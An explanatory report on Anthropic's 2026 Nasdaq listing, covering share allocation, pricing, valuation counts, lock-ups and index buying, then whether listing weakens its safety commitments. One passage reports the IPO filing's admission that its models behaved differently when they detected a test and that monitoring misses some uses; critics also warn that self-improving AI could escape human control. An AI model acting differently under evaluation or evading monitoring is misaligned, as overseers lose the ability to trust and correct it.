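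Anthropic's founders were almost certainly the existing holders who sold. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering, as Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reported. The 23,648,646 shares on sale from existing holders divide exactly by seven, the number of co-founders:

23,648,646 ÷ 7 = 3,378,378 shares each

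3,378,378 × $83 = $280.4 million

3,378,378 × $74 = $250.0 million

Each founder apparently planned to sell $250 million of stock at the middle of the price range and received 12% more than that. The stock sold was only about 1.4% of each founder's holding. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* had reported a plan to let existing shareholders sell some stock. Judging by the arithmetic, the early investors appear to have sold nothing in the offering itself.

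### Small savers and large suppliers

*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors, meaning individuals who buy for themselves. That is up to 196 million shares, worth $16.3 billion. In most large US offerings, the banks sell nearly all the shares to funds.

A retail allocation matters because only people who receive one can buy at the offer price. Someone who received 100 shares in the offering paid $8,300, while someone who bought the same number through a broker in the opening trade paid $11,150.

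Anthropic sold shares privately to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. They paid the same $83 a share as other investors, and their shares carry no general voting rights. The separate sale left more of the public offering for ordinary investors and raised $26 billion that did not depend on orders in that offering.

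About $12.5 billion of the private sale was money that Anthropic might have received later anyway. Google paid about $10 billion, and Zinner explains that this halved the $20 billion of financing Anthropic could still request from Google. AMD's $2.5 billion counts towards the $5 billion of stock it had agreed to buy as Anthropic put AMD's chips to use. Getting the money in November was still better, because Anthropic no longer has to meet the conditions attached to it.

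### Eleven days of trading

| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | Just over $97 |
| 20 November, close | Between $88 and $89 |
| 24 November, early trading | $82.78 |
| Lowest point that week | $73.85 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price on their fourth day of trading. Dina notes that SpaceX's took about a month to do so, and Facebook's fell below theirs on the second day in 2012. Anthropic's shares fell partly because of a wider sell-off in technology stocks, which had pushed the S&P 500 into a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from its peak. But the sell-off can't be the only cause, because Anthropic also missed a rally in AI shares on 23 November, when Nvidia brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive.

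Peter Andersen, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that the IPO, like most, "probably came in overpriced". Three brokers disagreed and began covering the stock with favourable ratings and target prices of up to $150.

So far the brokers look more accurate. The shares gained 15.9% on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December they had risen for six sessions in a row, and even investors who bought at the opening price of $111.50 were up 9%. Fisher's advice to wait also worked, but only for people who bought during the few days when the price was low.

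By 9:47 the next morning, 17 minutes after trading opened, the shares had touched a record $124.17 and dropped to $114.44, according to the Chinese news flash *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (每日经济新闻, 2026).

### One share price, three market values

News reports gave different values for Anthropic at the same share price because they counted different sets of shares. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* valued the company at $1.09 trillion at the offer price, while most newspapers used $1.5 trillion. The table shows the value calculated each way, and its first two rows include the underwriters' option.

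| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 7.7 billion | $0.64 trillion | $0.94 trillion |
| Class A and Class N | 13.4 billion | $1.11 trillion | $1.62 trillion |
| Fully diluted | About 18 billion | $1.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The top row is wrong as a value for the company because it leaves out Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A. The mistake is easy to make because Google Finance listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, and multiplying that by the share price would have left out more than 40% of Anthropic's value.

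The bottom row is the one to set beside the private rounds, which investors also priced on a fully diluted basis.

Comparing a fully diluted value with one that counts only existing shares can misstate how much a company has gained. Dina put Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion on 24 November, when the shares were at $82.78. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) put it at $1.58 trillion on 3 December, when they were at $121.04. The two values suggest a gain of 5% in nine days, but the share price rose 46%.

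The choice of share count also changes Anthropic's rank among companies. MarketWatch placed it just behind Meta, at $1.63 trillion. Anthropic would be well ahead on a fully diluted count, but a fair comparison would also include Meta's unissued shares.

### Money left on the table

If buyers were willing to pay $97 by the end of the first day, Anthropic arguably sold too cheaply at $83. The usual measure multiplies the difference by the number of shares in the offering:

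($97 − $83) × 980 million = $13.7 billion

This is the "money left on the table", and it went to whoever received shares in the offering. It is nearly three times Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but the 17% rise behind it is close to the average first-day gain for US IPOs since 1980.

Anthropic probably couldn't have sold all 980 million shares at $97, although the measure assumes it could. The closing price comes from the last few trades of the day, and selling 980 million more shares at that price would have required many more buyers willing to pay it. In the invented book above, some investors would pay $26, but they wouldn't buy all 10 million shares at that price.

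The answer also depends heavily on the day chosen:

| Price used | Money left on the table |
|---|---|
| First trade, $111.50 | $27.9 billion |
| First close, about $97 | $13.7 billion |
| 24 November, $82.78 | −$0.2 billion |
| 3 December close, $121.04 | $37.3 billion |

By this measure, the banks' price looked far too low on Thursday, about right by the following Tuesday and extremely low nine days after that. On 18 November, the banks could not have known which of these days to price the shares for.

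The better argument against the banks is that underwriters choose who gets the cheap shares and can favour funds that pay them for other services. A company can lose billions this way without being billed for it. But Anthropic sold only a small part of itself. Even the full $13.7 billion was under 1% of its value, and a company that expects to need hundreds of billions for computing has good reason to want its first public shareholders to be pleased with what they bought.

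### What the February investors made

Anthropic's fully diluted value at the IPO was $1.5 trillion, 3.9 times its $380 billion value at the Series G, but Series G investors did not earn that multiple on their money.

Series G investors paid $259.14 a share, according to Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies. That price is not directly comparable with $83 because the number of shares had since grown. At $259.14 a share, a value of $380 billion works out to about 1.47 billion shares, and by November there were about 18 billion. Anthropic had not sold nearly that many new shares, so it must have split its stock, replacing each old share with several new ones and leaving every owner's percentage unchanged.

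A split of ten for one fits the figures well. In billions of shares, after such a split:

- 14.7 at the Series G
- 1.1 sold in the May round
- 0.8 for the Public Benefit Fund
- 1.0 sold by Anthropic in the IPO, before the underwriters' option
- 0.3 sold privately to partners

These add up to 17.9 billion, very near the 18 billion that the IPO valuation implies. The investor's return then works out as follows:

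$259.14 ÷ 10 = $25.91 paid per share

$83 ÷ $25.91 = 3.2 times the money at the IPO price

$121.04 ÷ $25.91 = 4.7 times the money on 3 December

A fund that invested $100 million in February had shares worth about $320 million at the offer price and $467 million at the December close.

The gap between 3.2 and 3.9 comes from the new shares, but the earlier investors lose less than that gap suggests. When Anthropic sells a share for $83, they own a smaller part of a company with $83 more in the bank. They lose value only if the company sells the shares for too little or gives them away. The Public Benefit Fund's 5% is the only large block here that nobody paid for, so the February investors will lose value as the fund hands it out.

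### When the other shares can be sold

All these gains were mostly on paper, because the early investors had signed lock-ups. The traditional lock-up lasts 180 days and ends all at once, and 180 days is what Google Finance shows for Anthropic. The actual terms are more complicated. Anthropic published the earliest resale dates with its price range, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) took the amounts from the final prospectus:

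| Date | Shares released, at most | Total free to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 November | 1,127 million in the offering, 315 million held by staff | 1.44 billion |
| 15 December | 303 million | 1.75 billion |
| 5 January | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | 2.75 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | About 4.5 billion |

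More shares can be sold after each later set of results, roughly every two weeks, until the last become available about a year after the IPO. The agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has not yet issued.

The 315 million shares in the first row belonged to current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. At $83 each, the shares were worth $26 billion, and their owners could sell from the first day of trading. Giving staff easier access to their money was one reason for listing. Some of these owners may have helped push the price down from $111.50 by selling, but the trading records don't identify the sellers.

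Tying the largest releases to results makes sense because insiders always know more than the public about how a company is doing, and the gap is smallest just after it publishes its accounts.

Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, warned that all this stock could drag the price down for a year. The shares have since risen by more than a third, but this doesn't refute his warning, because none of the dated releases had happened by 6 December. A better reason to doubt it is that the dates are public. Investors who expect heavy selling on 15 December can sell on the 10th, so much of any fall should come early. US shares have on average fallen by only a few per cent around the end of a lock-up.

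Anthropic could do worse than average, since so little of it trades now. The 1.44 billion tradable shares are about 11% of those outstanding. If buyers suddenly want 100 million more, they must persuade the holders of 7% of the tradable stock to sell, compared with less than 1% if every share could be traded. Prices move further in both directions when so few shares are available. The small supply probably exaggerated both the fall to $73.85 and the recovery, and the swings should shrink as the lock-ups end.

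### The funds that have to buy

An index is a list of shares with a rule for how much each one counts. Index funds promise to match the list, so they must buy a company's shares when it joins, whatever the price. More than 200 products with over $800 billion follow the Nasdaq-100, which contains 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

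Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 before trading opens on 21 December. New companies used to wait months, but index providers relaxed their rules ahead of SpaceX's IPO, and Nasdaq now requires only 15 trading days. Anthropic would have met that requirement around 10 December, but Nasdaq added it to the regular yearly reshuffle instead because the two dates were so close (金融界, *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发*, 2026). Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange can't join the index, so eligibility was one advantage of choosing Nasdaq.

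JPMorgan analyst Min Moon expects more than $12 billion of buying, while Inquisitr cites market estimates of about $6 billion, three-quarters of it from the Invesco QQQ fund. At the 3 December price, these amounts equal 99 million and 50 million shares, or between 3% and 7% of the tradable stock.

Other index funds have already bought the shares. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close on 30 November, the day the shares rose 15.9%. Dina cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that passive funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. The timing suggests that index buying helped the recovery. But the shares had also gained more than 10% in the previous session, so it is hard to separate the effect of the funds' orders from that of traders buying ahead of them or of general enthusiasm for the shares.

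The technology writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares savers in index funds to force-fed geese, because the fast rule makes their funds buy a company before it has any record on the market. The criticism has some merit because everyone knows when the funds must buy, so traders can buy first and sell to them at a higher price. Based on JPMorgan's figure, if that added 10% to the price, the funds would pay around $1 billion too much, and their savers would bear the cost.

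Still, the harm to any one saver is small. A $12 billion purchase is 1.5% of $800 billion, so someone with $10,000 in such a fund would own about $150 of Anthropic. A longer wait might not protect that saver, since the funds could end up paying a higher price. The better argument for waiting is that more shares would reach the market before the funds buy.

Up to 303 million Anthropic shares come out of lock-up on 15 December, six days before the company joins the Nasdaq-100. That is at least three times as many as the index funds are likely to need on either estimate, so a trader who buys now to sell to the funds is also betting that most of Anthropic's early investors will keep their shares.

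## Keeping to the public benefit under shareholder pressure

The founders can outvote everyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November, so an ordinary shareholder revolt would fail. But its share price can still put pressure on the company. Anthropic's staff own shares, it will probably need to sell more shares, and investors will compare its results every quarter with those of competitors that may have made fewer promises about safety.

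### How pressure could reach the company

Shareholder pressure probably acts most directly through the staff. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), and pays them partly in stock. An engineer with 10,000 shares held about $1.2 million in stock on 3 December. If that engineer reports a fault that delays a major model, and the shares fall by 15%, the engineer loses about $180,000. This gives the engineer a reason to keep quiet even if nobody asks them to, and the founders' votes don't remove it.

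But a listing also makes it easier for employees to resign in protest, because they could sell their shares first. Before November, such an employee might have had a fortune in shares and no simple way to sell them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned anyway in September (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). On the day of the listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters.

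Five people who know the company, including former employees, told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. That is a small sample, and people who have left may be more critical than people who stayed. Still, most early employees came from the AI safety community, and that was bound to change as the company hired thousands of people in a few years. The culture has not disappeared, since more than 500 Anthropic employees had signed a public statement about pacing AI development by late July, making up nearly half of its signatories.

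Raising more money is a second source of pressure, and control of the votes is little help when a company needs new buyers for its shares. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Suppose it needs another $50 billion:

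At $83 a share: 602 million new shares, or 3.3% of the present 18 billion

At $60 a share: 833 million new shares, or 4.6%

If the share price fell 28%, existing holders would give up a further 1.3% of the company to new investors. A board that wanted to delay a model could accept that. The greater danger is a year in which investors won't buy shares at any reasonable price, because Anthropic would still have to pay most of its computing bills.

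Anthropic is best protected against takeover offers. The founders' votes can defeat a merger, and Delaware law doesn't oblige a PBC's directors to accept the highest bid. Neither protection helps if the founders want to sell. A competitor could hire the staff instead of buying the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, which made the staff's threat to resign much more credible.

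The risk of shareholder lawsuits gives Anthropic a reason to promise less. A shareholder who sues a PBC over lost profit will struggle, but one who sues over a false statement has a better chance. If Anthropic promises to pause whenever a model fails a certain test and then carries on, investors can cite the broken promise. A promise to decide each case on its merits is very hard to break. In its filing, Anthropic describes its decisions about developing and releasing models as "case by case", according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026).

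Shareholders who want to defend the mission in court have a different problem. To enforce the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside investors must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and keep that much until the case ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own, so 10% is roughly:

10% × 7.7 billion Class A shares = 770 million shares

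770 million × $83 = $64 billion

The threshold is more than half of all the shares now free to trade, and nobody who bought in the IPO can qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the Founder LLC can each enforce the terms without meeting it. So if the founders and the company ignored the Trust, the trustees would probably have to sue without help from public investors.

Anthropic's structure does less about competition than about any other pressure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told ABC News that American developers have made their models more careful about dangerous questions, while open-source Chinese models will probably answer anything. As competition grows, she asked of the American developers, "will they start to rethink some of those guardrails?" Anthropic's founders would feel that pressure in a private company too, but listing adds the pressure of reporting results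 publicly every quarter.

In June, Axios thought Anthropic's PBC status might lead some investors to discount the stock. The IPO priced above its range, so any discount was too small to prevent a successful sale, but nobody can know what price the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had been an ordinary corporation.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It tied safety tests to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would be dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. If a model reached a threshold before those safeguards were ready, the policy required Anthropic to pause, whatever its competitors did.

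In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made this one of its main charges against the company.

Under the policy as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger that other companies' AI already creates, the board and the Trust must also both explicitly approve the report.

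Suppose that a new model can help amateurs make a biological weapon, that its safeguards need another three months, and that a competitor has just released a similar model. Under the old commitment, Anthropic would have had to wait. Now Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide to proceed. If their reason was that the competitor had already made the danger unavoidable, they would also need the trustees to agree.

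That approval is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a model, so the change didn't remove every check. But the rule now specifies who decides instead of what must happen. Anthropic also wrote this rule itself and has shown that it will rewrite its policy.

The lawyers who designed the Trust expected commitments to get stronger over time. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), they explained that overriding the trustees would require increasingly large majorities of stockholders because of "the increasing need for commitment as the company's technology grows more powerful". The pause commitments instead weakened while the models improved greatly.

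Amodei defends the current position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because the benefits of AI are very large. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a much weaker promise than the old one, because outsiders can check whether a model has failed a test but not what a company's leaders believe.

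Amodei wants AI development to slow down, provided governments make everyone slow down. The essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems without meaningful human involvement.

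In October, Mowshowitz read the IPO filing to mean that Anthropic would accept the evaluators on its own but do the rest only if the whole industry did. Amodei now says the company has taken voluntary first steps towards all five principles and hopes to formalise them. The steps would be much more convincing if Anthropic wrote down which principles it would keep after a competitor refused.

Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise in February, before it faced any of the pressures that worry critics of the listing. It was still private, so no public shareholder could have demanded the change, and the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board that same month. The company had already hired lawyers for a possible IPO, so the prospect of a listing may have played some part, but competition is a simpler explanation.

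### The case that listing weakens safety

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety and many well-known people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of using safety as a brand to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that suits it and trying to amass power.

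The signatories seldom agree about AI. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, and Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that advocates building AI as fast as possible. The list also includes the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, several Fields medallists and the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving and Stephen Casper. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that the signatories all recognised how dangerous a company becomes when it "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

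Such a wide range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it doesn't make the individual charges any truer. A mathematician and an accelerationist may have signed for reasons that contradict each other. The charges have to stand on their own evidence, which varies:

- **Racing to build what it warns about.** Anthropic's own filing supports this. It told investors that it would lose to competitors unless AI took over more of the work of improving AI.
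- **Weakening its pledges.** The February change supports this too, although "quietly" is unfair if it means secretly, since Anthropic publishes the policy.
- **Self-serving lobbying.** This is harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to narrow a safety bill, SB 1047, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics can call that weakening a bill, and Anthropic can call it fixing one.

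The Future of Life Institute promoted the statement on the same day in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler was reporting other people's opinions. Anthropic would probably answer that its whole plan depends on being in front.

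The statement is about Anthropic's conduct in general and doesn't explain why selling shares to the public would make that conduct worse. A critic could explain it this way. Anthropic has now sold more than $100 billion of stock, partly on a plan for AI to improve AI, and has signed computing contracts that make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. If the plan starts to look too dangerous, abandoning it would reduce the wealth of nearly everyone making the decision and might leave the company unable to pay for chips it has already ordered. The founders could still choose to stop, but each year of growth would make stopping more expensive for them and for thousands of their colleagues.

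That argument is fairly strong, but it depends more on the contracts than on the listing. Anthropic signed most of them while it was private, and private investors also wanted growth. The listing adds a daily share price, so every employee can see how much market value the company has lost by being cautious.

### The case that it helps, or does little harm

Amodei defends staying at the frontier as part of what the company calls a "race to the top". If Anthropic adopts a safety practice and good candidates join because of it, competitors who lose those candidates have a reason to copy the practice. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. There is some evidence that this works. Two competing developers adopted similar frameworks within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026).

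Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Another difficulty is that competitors who copy Anthropic's promises can also follow it in dropping them. A company that has matched a pledge to pause has less reason to keep it once Anthropic has dropped its own.

The money from the IPO could also pay for caution. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. A rough version for Anthropic might assume that holding back a new model costs it a fifth of a quarter's revenue:

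20% × $17.0 billion = $3.4 billion

$131.9 billion in September + $117 billion from the share sales = about $249 billion in cash

$3.4 billion ÷ $249 billion = 1.4%

Anthropic could repeat that delay many times before running short of money, even if some customers never came back, whereas a struggling company might not survive one. But Anthropic could already have afforded the delay in September, when it would have used less than 3% of the company's cash, so the listing only added to reserves that private investors had provided.

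Disclosure is a better argument, because the listing clearly caused it. Speaking about OpenAI, Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law lets it keep so much private. Anthropic kept the Trust's agreement private for three years and published it only with the IPO filing.

According to Gadinis, Anthropic also admits in the filing that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis thinks Anthropic is good at writing rules and explaining its decisions, but weaker at monitoring its own failures. Companies in trouble have often hidden problems that insiders knew about, as Enron did before 2001. Securities law punishes such concealment,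 but only when the hidden fact matters to investors.

The founders' control is supposed to deal with the remaining pressure, and Anthropic points to its record. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders say the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Few companies could offer similar evidence of restraint, but Anthropic made that decision while it was private and had no quarterly results to explain.

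The evidence suggests that listing threatens safety less than competition does. Private ownership didn't preserve the pause commitments, and Anthropic could probably have stayed at the frontier for several more years on private money. The clearest benefit of listing is disclosure, and the clearest danger is that a large part of the staff now watch the share price.

### What happened to other listed PBCs

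In the Lawfare podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita's earlier research suggests that legal permission to look beyond shareholders is not enough. He, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel examined more than 100 private-equity takeovers between 2000 and 2019 in US states whose laws let directors consider employees, customers and other groups. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for themselves, but very little for anyone else.

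Those directors could choose whether to consider other interests, whereas a PBC's directors have a duty to do so. They also answered to shareholders who could replace them. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that directors will use a freedom just because the law gives it to them.

Few listed companies are public-benefit corporations, and the others are much smaller than Anthropic. ABC News names Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva. Veeva, the largest before Anthropic, was worth about $40 billion this summer, and Anthropic's IPO valuation was more than 37 times that.

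| Company | Business | How it became a listed PBC | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate | Universities | First PBC to hold an IPO, in 2017 | Sold most of its universities outside Mexico and Peru |
| Lemonade | Insurance | IPO in 2020 | Kept the form |
| Vital Farms | Eggs and butter | IPO in 2020 | Customers sued in 2021 over its animal-welfare claims |
| Coursera | Online courses | Became a PBC two months before its 2021 IPO | Agreed in 2025 to merge with its competitor Udemy |
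| Warby Parker | Glasses | Direct listing in 2021 | Kept the form |
| Allbirds | Shoes | IPO in 2021 | Lost more than 90% of its value in two years; investors sued in 2023 |
| Veeva | Software for drug companies | Listed in 2013, became a PBC in 2021 | Kept the form |

The two lawsuits in the table were about what the companies had told customers and investors, not the balancing duty. Listed PBCs have so far faced very little legal risk specific to the form. There is also little evidence of a legal benefit specific to it, because none of these companies has publicly given up a large share of its profits and then had to defend the decision in court.

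Activist investors have done more damage to companies that had a mission but didn't control their shareholder votes. Etsy, the online marketplace for crafts, went public in 2015 with a certificate for social responsibility from the nonprofit B Lab. In 2017 an activist fund with about 2% of the shares demanded changes. Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut about a fifth of its staff. B Lab required it to become a PBC to keep the certificate, and Etsy gave the certificate up instead. The French food company Danone adopted a legal status similar to a PBC's in 2020. Less than a year later, after two investment funds campaigned for a change, its board removed the chief executive who had championed the new status, though the company kept it.

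These cases suggest that control of the votes protects a mission better than a company's legal form does. If so, Anthropic's mission is safer from its shareholders than Etsy's or Danone's was. But at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the two other companies Fortune counted as having mission guardians, there was trouble when the guardian tried to use its power, though two cases are too few to generalize from.

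None of this is a good guide to Anthropic. Seven companies are too few for useful statistics, and most of them listed in 2020 or 2021, shortly before investors turned against young companies of every kind. The fall in Allbirds' shares is therefore weak evidence about PBCs.

Warby Parker's and Vital Farms' businesses are also too different from Anthropic's to show how it would handle shareholder pressure. Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for each pair it sells, which costs little and helps the brand, so its public benefit grows with sales. Anthropic's public benefit can require it to sell less. The possible harm differs too. If Vital Farms misjudges the balance between profit and public benefit, some hens live in worse conditions than customers believed, whereas Anthropic has told investors that a mistake with advanced AI could be catastrophic.

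### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's largest single commitment to the public is the Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 847 million Class N shares. They were worth $70 billion at the IPO price and about $102 billion on 3 December. They were 5% of the company before the IPO and are about 4.7% now that there are more shares.

If the board uses its option to add shares as Anthropic's value grows, two rises of 50% could bring the original 5% to 9%.

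In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. As the fund's sole owner, Anthropic has the final say over its gifts unless it binds itself to let someone else decide. The Trust can influence the gifts only through the directors it elects.

Ownership also affects the pace of giving. A private foundation in the United States must generally pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be $3.5 billion on $70 billion. The fund is not a foundation and has no such minimum. Anthropic has said the fund's shares will not be used for lobbying or political gifts, but it has not ruled out waiting years before giving.

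The fund has some reason to wait, because selling hundreds of millions of shares could push the price down, and the shares will fund more later if their price keeps rising. But a larger gift in 2035 would come too late for people who lose their jobs to AI in 2027. The fund also gives directors a charitable reason to want a high share price, since a $10 fall would cut its value by $8.5 billion. That is awkward for a board that is supposed to balance profit against other interests.

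The fund's own shares carry no general votes, so management can't use them to win elections. If the fund gives shares to an independent charity, those shares generally become Class A shares and gain votes, but not enough to threaten the founders' control.

Anthropic says that the fund and earlier pledges together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes. The founders' pledges account for about 8%, since they own around 10% of the company and have promised 80% of that. The fund adds 5%, and most of the rest presumably comes from employees' pledges and the company's programme for matching them. The fund is worth more than 300 times the $200 million that Anthropic had already committed to studying and addressing the effects of AI on jobs.

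### Signs to watch for

Anthropic's legal duties are so flexible that complying with them would not show whether it is keeping to its purpose. Its decisions over the next two or three years will be better evidence.

| What to watch | A good sign | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| The first benefit report after the listing | Targets set in advance, including some that Anthropic missed | Only favourable figures, with no earlier target |
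| A finished model that fails a safety test | A delay, with the lost revenue disclosed | A release after management changes the test |
| Risk reports that need the Trust's approval | The trustees reject one or demand changes | Repeated approval because competitors are just as dangerous |
| The Trust's directors | The trustees keep a director whom management wants to remove | Every choice suits the founders |
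| The Responsible Scaling Policy | A new commitment that doesn't depend on competitors | Another commitment dropped shortly before it would apply |
| The Public Benefit Fund | Independent people choose the gifts, at a published pace | The shares stay where they are |

A delayed release would be the most informative sign, but only if it made Anthropic miss the revenue investors expected. Companies postpone products for many reasons, including chip shortages, and a safety announcement can be good publicity. A delay that led to missed revenue would be much harder to explain as marketing. Sharma also suggests checking whether anyone who overrides a pause must record the reasons before the release rather than explain them afterward.

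The Trust will be harder to judge. If the trustees privately threaten to replace a director and management gives way, the public won't know, and the Trust will look weak even though it worked. An open fight would be easier to see, but the founders and employees might overrule the trustees. Anthropic could make the Trust's influence easier to measure by reporting each year how often the trustees objected to a decision and what the company did in response. This could go in the commentary that the Trust already writes for the annual benefit report.
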